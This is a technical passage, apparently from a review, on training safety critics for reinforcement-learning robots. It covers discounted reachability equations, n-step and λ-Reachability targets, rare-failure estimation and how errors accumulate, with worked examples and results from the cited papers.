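Castellano and colleagues rule out the spurious solution by giving the network some data they know to be safe. A critic that outputs 1 everywhere cannot fit even a single point labelled 0. The agent then runs episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network currently rates safe. The algorithm labels each recorded step using the right-hand side of the equation and adds the steps labelled unsafe to the training set. Once the network fits every label, the algorithm recomputes the labels with the updated network and retrains until labels and predictions agree.

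They found that the known-safe data helped stop the network from rating everything unsafe. In preliminary tests on a simulated pendulum, their critic did better than a well-known discounted one. But known-safe data determine the ratings only in the region they come from. A known-safe point in room A forces the correct rating for B but leaves the ratings for C and D undetermined. The proof also covers only functions that satisfy the equation in every state, while the trained network satisfies it only on the recorded steps.

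### What a discount factor buys

Most researchers add a discount factor instead. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, used the equation

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ max{ℓ(s), V(s′)}

In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) treat γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, the run ends immediately and only the present danger counts. Since γ multiplies the next estimate, the backup is a contraction.

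In the patrol example with γ = 0.9, the only solution is −1.1 in A and −1 in B. If training starts from the false solution of +3, both estimates are below zero after eleven passes. With γ = 0.99 this takes about 110 passes, and without discounting it never happens.

This guarantee let researchers use standard reinforcement learning methods on much larger safety problems. The older approach, solving the equation on a grid, had worked in practice for systems with at most six state variables, according to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024). Fisac and colleagues learned safe sets and controllers for simulated systems with up to 18. The survey describes their equation as the most frequently used one. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) later used it to train camera-based safety filters in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained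 Vision Models*. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) relies on the same contraction argument for a discounted reachability critic.

### The price is distant failure

The value of −1.1 in room A is slightly below the true value of −1. Fisac's equation replaces the maximum with an average of the maximum and ℓ(s), which can't be higher than the maximum, so the discounted value is never above the true one. Discounting therefore causes false-safes, unlike the false solutions of the undiscounted equation, which cause false alarms.

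To see how large the error can get, suppose that ℓ is −1 at every step until a certain failure, where it is +1. Write Vⱼ for the value j steps before the failure, so V₀ = 1. Before the failure, the equation becomes

Vⱼ = −(1 − γ) + γVⱼ₋₁, or equivalently Vⱼ + 1 = γ(Vⱼ₋₁ + 1)

The quantity V + 1 starts at 2 and shrinks by the factor γ with each step back, so

Vⱼ = 2γʲ − 1

This is below zero, and therefore counts as safe, once γʲ is less than one half.

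| γ | Certain failure counts as safe from | Warning time at 50 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps away | about 0.1 seconds |
| 0.99 | 69 steps away | about 1.4 seconds |
| 0.999 | 693 steps away | about 14 seconds |

(These figures come from solving the equation by hand for this example, not from an experiment or a published result.)

The distance also depends on the scale of the danger signal. With γ = 0.99, the critic misses a failure with a signal of +0.1 when it is 10 or more steps away. If the signal is +10, the critic doesn't miss the failure until it is 239 steps away. Two signals that mark the same states as failures can therefore give very different warning times. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.5 doubles the distance from 69 to 138 steps, but it also raises a false alarm on every safe path that is about to pass within 0.5 of the boundary.

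A fallback controller trained on these values can choose the wrong action. Suppose one path immediately passes an obstacle with a margin of 0.1 and is clear from then on. Another keeps a margin of 1 for 200 steps and then crashes. With γ = 0.99, the first path has a value of about −0.11 and the second about −0.73, so the controller takes the path to the crash. Ganai and colleagues list this kind of conflict between the best discounted and best undiscounted behaviour as an unsolved problem.

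Discounting shrinks failure probabilities too. With γ = 0.99, a state 200 steps from certain failure has a value of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. With a threshold of 0.2, every state at least 161 steps from certain failure is classified as safe. The estimate is also ambiguous, because 0.13 could equally mean a 13% chance of failing right now.

### More data does not help

All these figures assume that the critic solves the discounted equation exactly. More data, a larger network or longer training can only bring a critic closer to that solution, which is wrong. Learning adds a separate error that can raise or lower the estimate.

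Hsu and colleagues studied reach-avoid problems, where the agent has to reach a target without failing on the way and the two kinds of error can be separated. If discounting cuts a run short before the target, the run counts as unsuccessful, while in a pure avoidance problem a run cut short before a crash counts as safe. Discounting therefore makes a reach-avoid critic too cautious. They prove this for every γ below 1, so an exact solution would never predict success where it is impossible.

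Yet their trained critics sometimes predicted success when the learned policy then failed. The measured rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars and 20% for a simulated lunar lander. Discounting can't explain these errors, so they must come from imperfect learning, either of the values or of the policy.

For pure avoidance, both kinds of error can produce false-safes, and they are harder to tell apart. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the one-step humanoid critic that scored 49% of doomed states as safe used a γ that rose from 0.9 to 0.99. Another one-step critic, which they describe as having γ = 1, scored 47% as safe. The similar results suggest that discounting wasn't the main problem, but only if Chen and colleagues changed a default setting for the second critic. At that setting, their method randomly ignores the next estimate 1% of the time, which for one-step targets averages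 out to exactly Fisac's equation with γ = 0.99. If they left it on, the comparison can't show how much discounting contributed.

### Raising γ during training

Moving γ closer to 1 pushes the false-safes further from the failure, but it also weakens the contraction. Halving the critic's largest error can take j passes, where j is the power at which γʲ falls to one half. The table uses the same condition, so j is also the number of steps from which the critic misses the example's failure. It is 69 at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999.

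A common compromise is to anneal γ, starting with a low value and raising it during training. The early passes remove large errors quickly, and the later ones let the critic detect failure from further away. Hsu and colleagues tried this on a simple navigation task, first with a table of values and then with a neural network. As γ rose, the set of states rated safe grew towards the true safe set, and the network could track the change as long as γ rose slowly.

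Annealing doesn't remove the trade-off, because the final γ still sets the error. A schedule that ends at 0.99, like that of Chen and colleagues, leaves a 69-step limit in the example above. If γ reaches 1, the false solutions come back. An annealed critic has the advantage of approaching the true value from below, since discounted values never exceed it and the false solutions are never below it. With exact backups the critic would settle on the true value, but with noisy ones an overestimate can again enter a loop and stay there.

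Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same dilemma for an earlier discounted method, whose safe set becomes exact only as the discounting, and with it the contraction, disappears. They also object that Fisac's discount is ad hoc, because it doesn't follow from any objective for a whole trajectory. (λ-Reachability, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, controls stability and accuracy with separate parameters, which the next section explains.)

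### Discounting without changing the sign

The false-safes arise because Fisac's equation mixes the negative ℓ of the present with the positive ℓ of the future. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid the mixing by discounting the danger signal itself. They develop the theory for reaching a target in continuous time. For avoiding danger in discrete steps, the corresponding equation is

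V(s) = max{ℓ(s), γV(s′)}

Multiplying a number by the discount factor γ shrinks its magnitude but doesn't change its sign. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their backup is a contraction and that its solution has the correct sign. Their numerical results closely match those of conventional solvers.

In the example of certain failure, this equation gives V = γʲ, which is positive at any distance but can be very small. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.13 at 200 steps and about 0.001 at 693. On an endless safe run the value is 0, whether the agent keeps a margin of 1 or of 5, because the discount shrinks the distant margins towards zero. To detect a failure 693 steps away, the critic must therefore distinguish 0.001 from 0, and an error of 0.01 in the network would be enough to hide any failure more than 458 steps away. In practice, distant failures can still go undetected, but now because of learning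 error, which better training can reduce.

Discounted failure probabilities have the same property. The exact probability is above 0 in every state where failure is possible, so a threshold of 0 would flag all of those states. But a network's estimates have small errors everywhere, so in practice a threshold of 0 would flag almost every state.

### When two critics depend on each other

So far, the policy has been either fixed or the safest one available. In most applications the agent also wants reward, and then the safety critic has to evaluate a policy that keeps changing. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train two critics together. The safety critic, Y, uses Fisac's equation to estimate the danger of the current policy. The joint critic, Q, estimates reward but caps it at the safety margin. Leaving out random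 disturbances, and with a higher Y meaning more danger, its equation is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, −ℓ(s)} + γ min{r + Q(s′, a′), −Y(s, a)}

where a′ is the action with the highest Q in the next state. An action with a large expected reward but little safety margin gets a low Q, so the agent avoids it.

Each backup is a contraction if the other critic stays fixed, but this is not guaranteed when both change. Suppose two actions have joint values of 5.00 and 5.01, and one leads to a danger of −1 and the other to +1. A change of 0.02 in Q can switch the agent from one action to the other, which changes the safety critic's target by about 2. That change then feeds back into Q. Rao and colleagues don't show that training will diverge, only that their analysis can't guarantee a contraction.

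Their solution is to let the safety critic learn much faster than the joint critic, so that it adjusts to each policy before the policy changes much. They prove that training then converges to a policy that earns the most reward possible while staying safe, provided the values are stored in a finite table. The proof assumes, among other things, that training ends up close to values that already give a safe policy. It also requires multiplying the safety margin by a large constant, so that the cap never lowers the value of a safe action. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 per step and a smallest safety margin of 0.1, their formula gives a factor of 1,010. They warn that large factors can make training numerically unstable and have to be tuned by hand.

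They also tested a neural-network version on eleven simulated control tasks, with an adversary disturbing the robot. Its average cost per episode never exceeded 0.03. A conventional safety filter reached 0.35 on one task and earned less reward on ten of the eleven. These results are encouraging for the policy but don't measure whether the safety critic's estimates were correct. Because the critic uses Fisac's equation, the set of states it rates safe is exact only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

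## Bias against variance: how many steps to observe before bootstrapping

Selection bias, false solutions and the slow spread of the failure signal all enter a training target through the critic's estimate of the next state. A target that uses more of the recorded run and less of the critic limits all of them. For a cost critic, the n-step target adds up n observed costs and uses the critic only for what comes afterwards:

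c₀ + γc₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹cₙ₋₁ + γⁿĈ(sₙ, aₙ)

The n-step target is the TD target when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo target when n is the length of the run. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) gives a simpler version for a failure-probability critic. Without discounting, the target is 1 if the run fails within the observed steps and otherwise the critic's estimate for the state reached. In the corridor from the first section, two-step targets bring cell 1 to its correct value in three passes instead of five.

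TD(λ) avoids having to pick a single n. It averages the n-step targets of every length, with a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹ on each, so the average length is 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0 this is the one-step target, and as λ approaches 1 it becomes the Monte Carlo target. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty weight in constrained training, which happens to share the symbol.)

### What a longer target buys and costs

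If the critic's estimates are all too low by b, an n-step target is too low by γⁿb. With γ = 0.99 and n = 50, γⁿ is 0.605, so each backup removes about 40% of the error, compared with 1% for a one-step target. This greatly weakens selection bias. In the earlier example, every action had a cost of 0.2 per step and the critic settled at 1.07 instead of 2. With five-step targets, the final error satisfies b = 0.9⁵ × (b + 0.103), so b ≈ 0.15. The critic then settles at 1.85, which is correctly above the limit of 1.5.

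In most real problems, unlike in that example, costs vary, and a longer target adds up more of that variation. The table assumes that the costs at different steps vary independently and by the same amount, with γ = 0.99.

| Steps observed | Share of the critic's error left in the target | Standard deviation of the observed costs (one step = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 3.0 |
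| 50 | 0.605 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 7.0 |
| Whole run | 0 | 7.1 |

A robot that starts to stumble usually keeps stumbling, so costs within a run tend to rise together. This makes long sums of costs noisier than they would be if the costs at each step were independent.

An undiscounted reachability critic has no γⁿ factor to shrink its errors, but longer targets still help because they leave fewer backups between a state and the failure ahead of it. In the earlier example of unavoidable failure, one-step targets made a state ten steps before the failure look safe. With ten-step targets, that distance would grow to a hundred steps.

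Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, turned the trade-off into a bound. In their setup, training runs in phases, and each phase uses m fresh runs from every state, with each reward or cost between −1 and 1. Let E be the critic's largest error in any state. With probability at least 1 − q, one phase of n-step training gives

E_new ≤ (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × √(3 ln(n/q)/m) + γⁿ E_old

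The first term comes from noise in the observations and grows with n. The second is what remains of the critic's previous error and shrinks with n. With γ = 0.9, m = 3,000, q = 0.1 and a starting error of 1, the bound after one phase is 0.76 for 25-step targets and 0.95 for one-step targets. But the 25-step bound levels off at 0.74, while the one-step bound drops below it in the seventh phase and keeps falling toward 0.48.

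Kearns and Singh concluded that training should begin with long targets and shorten them as the critic improves. They tried this on a ring of five states, where shortening the targets over time did better than any fixed length they tested.

### One failure in a thousand runs

Variance is a much bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose a state leads to failure with probability 0.001. A sample of 1,000 runs from that state has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of containing no failures, in which case a Monte Carlo critic would estimate the failure probability as 0. There is also a 26% chance of two or more failures, which would make the estimate at least twice the true value. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the failure probability takes about 100,000 runs.

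Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe this problem in terms of relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true quantity. If an agent fails with probability p and someone counts the failures in N runs, the relative variance is about 1/(pN), so it explodes as failures become rarer. Tangri and Calliess get round this by not counting failures. They estimate the mean μ and variance σ² of a run's total cost, and then apply Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution when μ is below the limit d:

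P(total cost ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²)

With a mean μ of 50, a standard deviation σ of 10 and a limit of 150, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 1%, even if no recorded run had a cost near 150. Every run with a nonzero cost helps to estimate μ and σ, so the relative variance is about 1/(fN), where f is the share of such runs.

Agents trained on three simulated tasks with a permitted violation rate of 2% had actual rates of 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%. The inequality has to hold for every possible distribution, so it makes the agent very cautious. On a walking task with a limited battery, the agent earned a reward of 81, while a method that counted violations earned 203 and broke the limit 3% of the time. Assuming a bell curve would have removed the caution, but on this task it would also have underestimated the violation rate by a factor of about two million.

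The method needs costs that show up in ordinary runs. If the only cost is the crash itself, f equals p and the advantage disappears.

### What other runs can contribute

A Monte Carlo estimate for a state uses only the runs that passed through that state. Cheikhi and Russo illustrate this waste of data with an online shop that wants to know which of 100 page designs sells the most. Few visitors click through to the checkout and few of those buy, so comparing the designs by counting each one's sales, as Monte Carlo does, would take an enormous number of visitors. TD multiplies each design's click rate by a single sale rate for the checkout page, which it estimates from the visitors to all 100 designs.

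Their theorem gives the exact ratio of TD's mean squared error to Monte Carlo's when data are plentiful. The ratio is a weighted average over later states of the share of runs reaching each one that came through the state being evaluated. In the side-door example from the first section, one in a hundred of the runs through cell 3 had come in by the door, so TD's squared error at the door would be about a hundredth of Monte Carlo's. In a simulated process 120 steps long, with five possible states at each step, Cheikhi and Russo found that TD's squared error was about five times smaller than Monte Carlo's for the values of single states and up to 100 times smaller for the difference in value between two states.

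With rare failures, the gain depends heavily on where the runs start. Suppose a robot falls in stages. A slip leads to a stumble, a stumble to a loss of balance, and a loss of balance to a fall, each with probability 0.1. The chance that a slip ends in a fall is 0.001. If 1,000 runs start with a slip, perhaps 100 reach the stumble, 10 the loss of balance, and 1 the fall. TD multiplies 100/1,000 by 10/100 by 1/10 and gets 1/1,000, the same as the Monte Carlo estimate.

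If the 1,000 runs are instead split evenly between starts at each of the three stages, TD can estimate each probability of 0.1 from at least 333 cases, and the standard error for the whole chain falls from 100% of the true value to just under 30%. This is a reason to start some of a safety critic's practice runs in states that are already dangerous.

Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, proved a much more general result for least-squares TD, which solves the bootstrapped equations for a table of states directly instead of by repeated updates. In their examples, the number of observed steps that Monte Carlo needs grows exponentially with the number of states, while for least-squares TD it grows only polynomially. The result requires that runs start throughout the region of interest and that the individual steps towards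 failure are reasonably likely. If a bolt snaps without warning once in a thousand runs, there are no intermediate stages to learn from, and bootstrapping has no advantage.

As in the side door example, pooling is also biased when a robot's route affects its risk. Recording the route in the state removes the bias, but then runs from different routes never share a state, and the gain from pooling disappears. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how best to balance the two. Long targets also lose some of the gain, because each one depends on the luck of a single run for n steps, even after that run has joined the others.

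### Long targets from old data

A one-step target takes its next action from the current policy, so it can use data from an older policy. An n-step target also contains n − 1 later actions that the older policy chose. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (Rowland, Dabney and Munos, 2019) shows that uncorrected n-step training converges to the value of a hybrid policy, which takes one action in every n from the current policy and the rest from the older one.

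This can be dangerous for a safety critic. Suppose a cautious old policy had a cost of 0.1 per step and the new policy has a cost of 0.2, with γ = 0.9. The true discounted cost of the new policy is 2. Uncorrected five-step targets would give an estimate of 1.24, which is below a limit of 1.5, and collecting more data from the old policy wouldn't fix the error. One-step targets would give the correct value.

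Rowland and colleagues argue that uncorrected targets work so well in agents trained for reward, including Rainbow and R2D2, two of the leading agents of the time, because accepting a little bias reduces noise and speeds up learning. They also prove, for a related method, that a certain amount of this bias can leave the agent's choice of best action unchanged, but this doesn't help when the critic's estimate has to be compared with a fixed limit.

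The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies the observed outcomes by the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random and the new one takes the first 80% of the time. Each recorded action multiplies the weight by 1.6 if it is the first action and by 0.4 if it is the second. The average weight stays at 1, which is why the correction removes the bias. But the standard deviation of the weights is about 4 for a 10-step target and nearly 1,900 for a 50-step target. At 50 steps, more than half of the runs get a weight below 0.0001. If one of these runs contains the only recorded failure, that failure has almost no effect on the estimate.

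Retrace caps each factor at 1. This limits the noise and still leads to the correct values, but it shortens the useful part of each run. In the same example, the average weight falls to 3% after ten actions. Rowland and colleagues prove that when the old data rarely cover the situations that the new policy gets into, no update rule can combine low noise, fast convergence and a correct final answer on every problem. Newer methods can still improve the trade-off. *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* (2026) introduces a variant called Ex-Retrace, which more often achieved the same speed with less bias on randomly generated problems, though not on all of them.

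Importance weighting can also fail completely if a recovery controller sometimes takes over from the agent. Many such controllers are deterministic, and Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, point out that the weight is then undefined, because a single fixed action has no probability density to divide by. When they did have a usable density, the importance-weighted estimate had up to 13 orders of magnitude more variance than their own method, which leaves the recovery steps out of the calculation. (These figures are for the gradient that trains the policy, not for a critic's targets, but the weights have the same form.)

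Their critic avoids the problem by estimating the value of the agent and the recovery controller together, because the data came from the two combined. This is sensible if the controller remains after training, but it doesn't work for a critic that has to predict what the agent would do alone.

### λ-Reachability

Chen and colleagues brought the idea behind TD(λ) to reachability critics. For each training example, their method draws a random length n, using the same weights as TD(λ), and computes

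target = max{ℓ₀, ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ₋₁, b}

With probability δⁿ, b is the critic's estimate for the state reached after n steps. Otherwise b is a number below every possible ℓ, so it has no effect. The survival constant δ, which is slightly below 1, makes the backup a contraction. Each backup multiplies the largest error by at most the average of δⁿ, which is about 0.5 when λ and δ are both 0.99. For one-step targets with the same δ, the factor is 0.99.

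The target doesn't discount anything within the observed steps, so the solution approaches the true undiscounted danger as λ approaches 1, even if δ is fixed. This avoids the trade-off that γ forces in Fisac's equation.

Chen and colleagues suggest raising λ during training, whereas Kearns and Singh's schedule lowers it. For ordinary discounted costs, one-step and n-step targets have the same correct solution, so eventually only the noise matters. But in λ-Reachability, the solution itself gets more accurate as λ rises, which is why the advice differs.

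Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 37 joints. Its three tasks were to balance on flat ground, to balance on slopes and stairs, and to stay upright while balls flew at it. They trained a policy for each task and kept it fixed, then recorded 2,048 simulated robots for 1,000 steps each, with random disturbances that pushed many of them towards failure.

The table shows the share of doomed states that each critic scored as safe. A state counts as doomed if the recorded run breaks the safety rule at that state or later. The first and last rows show the two critics from the first section's comparison, now with results for all the tasks.

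| False-safe rate (%) | Simulated, flat | Simulated, rough | Simulated, balls | Real, flat | Real, balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step baseline | 49.3 | 59.7 | 60.5 | 45.2 | 72.2 |
| λ = 0 | 47.4 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 31.8 | 54.0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 31.9 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 18.8 | 48.4 |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 20.3 | 31.8 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 20.3 | 30.5 |
| Complete outcomes | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 19.9 | 23.2 |

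In simulation, the critic with λ = 0.99 also gave at least 98% of the possible warning time on every task, while the baseline gave about 22%. Most of the improvement came as λ rose from 0.5, where targets average 2 steps, to 0.95, where they average 20. Capping the targets at 50 steps instead of 200 made almost no difference on flat ground and raised the false-safe rate for thrown balls only from 6.2% to 7.5%.

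A critic that called every state unsafe would score perfectly on both warning time and false-safes, and the results table in Chen and colleagues' paper has no false-alarm rate. They do report the average squared error, which would be high for such a critic, but it is a poor guide to false-safes. On the task with thrown balls, the error was 0.13 for λ = 0.99 and 0.18 for the baseline, a small difference given that the baseline missed ten times as many doomed states.

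The conditions also suited long targets. The data came from the policy being evaluated, so no correction was necessary, and the disturbances made failures common. Long targets would have been much noisier or more biased if the agent had failed only once in a thousand runs, or if the policy had changed every day.

### Slow learning or a wrong solution?

Chen and colleagues conclude that one-step bootstrapping can't reliably carry information about distant failures back to earlier states. Their results with the λ = 0 critic can't settle this, because it is the supposedly undiscounted critic from the previous section. With δ at its default of 0.99, that critic trains on the same discounted equation as the baseline.

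Short training is another possible explanation. The simulated critics started with an estimate of −2 ("very safe") everywhere and trained for only 2,000 gradient steps. Their targets came from a delayed copy of the network that moved 5% of the way towards the current one every ten steps, so it lagged by about 200 steps. If the failure signal moved back one state per 200 steps, it would get only about ten states back by the end of training. A network that generalises between similar states would spread the signal faster, but many doomed states could still have kept estimates close to their starting value.

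The exact solutions suggest that slow learning was the larger problem. Take the example from the previous section, where ℓ is −1 until a certain failure at +1, and let δ = 0.99. Solving the equation by hand, with no cap on n, shows how far away the failure has to be before it counts as safe:

| λ | Certain failure counts as safe from |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69 steps away |
| 0.5 | 70 steps away |
| 0.95 | 90 steps away |
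| 0.99 | 167 steps away |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.95 improves the exact solution only modestly, but it cut the measured false-safe rate on flat ground from 47% to 0.4%. Swapping the values of λ and δ doesn't change the solution in this example, but the robot's critic missed 32% of doomed states on flat ground with λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, and 18% with the values swapped. These differences probably come from how fast the critic learned. However, the robot's danger signal is more complicated than the example's, and discounting matters more if the signal is only slightly above zero at failure. Training one-step critics with several values of δ until they stop improving would settle the question.

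### On the real robot

For the hardware tests, Chen and colleagues trained the critics in simulation, then ran them on recordings made while the team pushed a real G1 or threw balls at it. The gap between the baseline and λ = 0.99 shrank from 49 percentage points to 25 on flat ground, and from 54 to 42 with thrown balls. On flat ground, λ = 0.5 did best, with a false-safe rate of 18.8%, and gave 84% of the possible warning time.

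Part of the remaining gap may come from differences in training loss rather than target length. The λ critics in the hardware tests had extra loss terms, including one that trained them to classify states as safe or unsafe, and the baseline didn't. In simulation, where Chen and colleagues switched these terms off, λ = 0 and the baseline performed almost equally. On the real robot, λ = 0 was ahead by 13 points on flat ground and 18 with thrown balls. The extra terms are the most likely reason, so the fairest comparison is among the λ critics.

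Chen and colleagues suggest that λ = 0.5 did best on flat ground because critics trained with long targets need a predictable future, and the robot's noisy sensors make its future hard to predict. They contrast this with the thrown balls, whose smooth paths were tracked by a motion-capture system. But if long targets were the problem, the critic trained on complete outcomes should have done worst, because its targets were the longest. On flat ground it had a false-safe rate of 19.9% and the same 84% of the warning time. The false-safe rates for λ = 0.5, 0.95 and 0.99 are also within two points of each other, and each critic comes from a single training run, so chance could easily explain the order.

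## How small errors add up across many backups

A critic's estimates can end up far from the true values even if every backup is nearly right. Each backup adds a small error of its own, because the network can't fit every target exactly or because the data are sparse. It also copies any error already in the next state's estimate.

To see how large the total can get, write e(s, a) for the error that training leaves at one backup, so that the trained critic satisfies

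Ĉ(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[Ĉ(s′, a′)] + e(s, a)

The true cost C satisfies the same equation without e. Subtracting one from the other gives an equation for the critic's total error, D = Ĉ − C:

D(s, a) = e(s, a) + γ E[D(s′, a′)]

Suppose e never exceeds ε in either direction, and let M be the largest total error in any state. Then M ≤ ε + γM, so

M ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1.0. Failure probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so this bound guarantees nothing, even though the critic fits every target to within one percentage point.

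For example, suppose failure is certain and every backup is 0.01 too low. The estimate j steps before the failure is then 2 × 0.99ʲ − 1. With a threshold of 0.2, the critic rates states as safe when they are 51 or more steps from the failure, compared with 161 or more for an exact solution of the discounted equation. (Fisac's equation gave the same formula earlier, because mixing in a little of the present signal of −1 at every step amounts to a constant error of −0.01.) If every backup is 0.01 too high instead, the estimate for a path that never fails crosses the threshold after 23 backups and keeps rising towards 1.

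### When errors cancel

Repeatedly substituting the equation for D into itself gives the total error as a sum along the path ahead:

D = E[e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …]

The sum reaches the bound only if every error has the same sign and the maximum size. If the signs vary, much of the error cancels. The table compares three cases along a single path. In the last two, each backup's error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the table gives the standard deviation of the total error.

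| γ | Every error is +0.01 | Independent errors | Neighbouring errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 0.999 | 10.00 | 0.22 | 0.97 |

Real critics probably resemble the last column more than the middle one. Consecutive states look alike, so a network whose estimate is too low in one state will usually be too low in the next. Some causes also push every error in the same direction. For example, if the agent's behaviour is getting more dangerous during training, a delayed copy of the network gives targets that are too low everywhere.

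Unlike selection bias, compounding error doesn't require a choice between actions, so it can occur even with a fixed policy and one action per state. It can make a cost critic's estimates too high or too low. The two can combine, because selection bias produces errors that all have the same sign.

The total error D, which is the gap between the critic and the truth, can be large even when the training loss is low, because the loss only measures e, the gap between the critic and its target.

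### Errors under a maximum

An undiscounted reachability critic has no γ to shrink old errors, so the total error can grow by ε at every backup. If ε is 0.01, the total can reach 1 after 100 backups and 10 after 1,000.

The estimates have a lower bound, set by the danger signal, but no upper bound. On the endless patrol between two safe rooms, errors of +0.01 would keep raising the estimate for as long as training continued. The next section covers this kind of runaway growth.

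Even errors that average zero don't fully cancel. On a safe path where ℓ stays constant, the maximum in each backup removes dips below ℓ but keeps rises above it. Independent errors of size 0.01 would raise the estimate by about 0.07 on average over 100 steps.

The danger signal can also hide errors. For example, a car squeezes past a parked lorry with 0.5 metres to spare and then has at least 2 metres of clearance. Beyond the lorry, accumulated errors have raised the critic's estimate from −2 to −1. At the lorry the target is max{−0.5, −1} = −0.5, which is correct, and earlier states inherit this value. Testing the critic only on the approach would therefore miss the error beyond the lorry.

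The same maximum can make a dangerous error look plausible. If the car will crash after passing the lorry, the true value is +1. But if errors have lowered the estimate to −0.8, the target at the lorry is still −0.5, so the critic rates the coming crash as an ordinary near miss.

### Actions that the data never contained

The errors so far have been small, but a much larger one can enter in offline reinforcement learning, where a critic learns from a fixed dataset. This approach suits problems where nobody would let an agent learn by trial and error. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, for example, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) trained a ship-steering agent on two years of recorded traffic in the Singapore Strait.

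Suppose the captains in such data always slow down before a busy crossing, at a cost of 1. Nobody ever sped up there, which would have cost 5. The network still estimates a cost for speeding up, which might be 0.2. A target that takes the lowest estimate over all actions uses the 0.2, and further backups carry it to earlier states. With γ = 0.99 and no other costs, the critic estimates a cost of 0.16 twenty steps before the crossing. The true cost from there is 0.82 for slowing down and 4.1 for speeding up.

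This is extrapolation error. An agent that could act would speed up once, incur the cost and correct the estimate, but nothing in a fixed dataset contradicts it. More recordings of the same captains wouldn't help. *GTRL* (2026), a paper on learning to reach distant goals from recorded data, gives extrapolation error as the reason why taking the best estimate over all actions is unsafe offline. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, state that it causes a reachability critic to underestimate the hazard.

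Taking the minimum explains the direction of the error, but extrapolation error can occur without it. Evaluating a fixed policy also requires an estimate for every action the policy would take, and the network's estimates for actions missing from the data can be too high or too low.

Two methods from 2019 made the problem widely known. BCQ restricted the target to actions resembling those in the data, and BEAR kept the learned policy within the range of actions that the data support. A newer approach avoids asking about unseen actions at all. Keswani and colleagues, like Brahmanage and Kumar, use an expectile, a kind of lopsided average over the recorded actions. If two recorded actions have costs of 1 and 3 and occur equally often, their ordinary average is 2. Training can instead penalise an estimate nine times as heavily for being above a recorded value as for being below it. The best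 estimate V then minimises

0.9(V − 1)² + 0.1(V − 3)²

which gives V = 1.2. This is close to the minimum, and it uses only actions that someone took. It is still a soft form of minimum, though, so some selection bias remains, and Keswani and colleagues also take the higher of two hazard estimates. (Other methods add a penalty for unseen actions, which a later section covers.)

### Measuring error against distance

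The bound doesn't show whether errors accumulate in practice. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of 256 to 4,096 states, each with two actions. The right action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step has a cost of 1 until the agent reaches the end, so without discounting, the true cost of a state is the number of steps left.

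The experiment compared one-step and 64-step targets for training DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method. In the longest lock, information from the end needs about 4,096 backups to reach the start with one-step targets and 64 with 64-step targets. The data covered every state and action, which largely rules out extrapolation error.

Both versions fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the truth. Its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock, and its performance dropped faster as the locks got longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates gave little or no improvement.

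The growth with distance fits the sum of errors, but selection bias may also have contributed. DQN's target uses the higher of the two actions' estimated values, and a wrong action in the kth state wastes only k steps. The two actions are therefore almost tied near the start of the lock, where selection bias would be strongest. Repeating the test with a fixed policy would separate the two effects.

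Park and colleagues also ran four standard offline methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the methods solved all four tasks. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks, but not enough to master them. Switching one method to n-step targets, with the same network and training objective, substantially improved its results on many of the tasks. These agents learned to reach goals rather than avoid harm, but a cost critic copies errors backwards in the same way.

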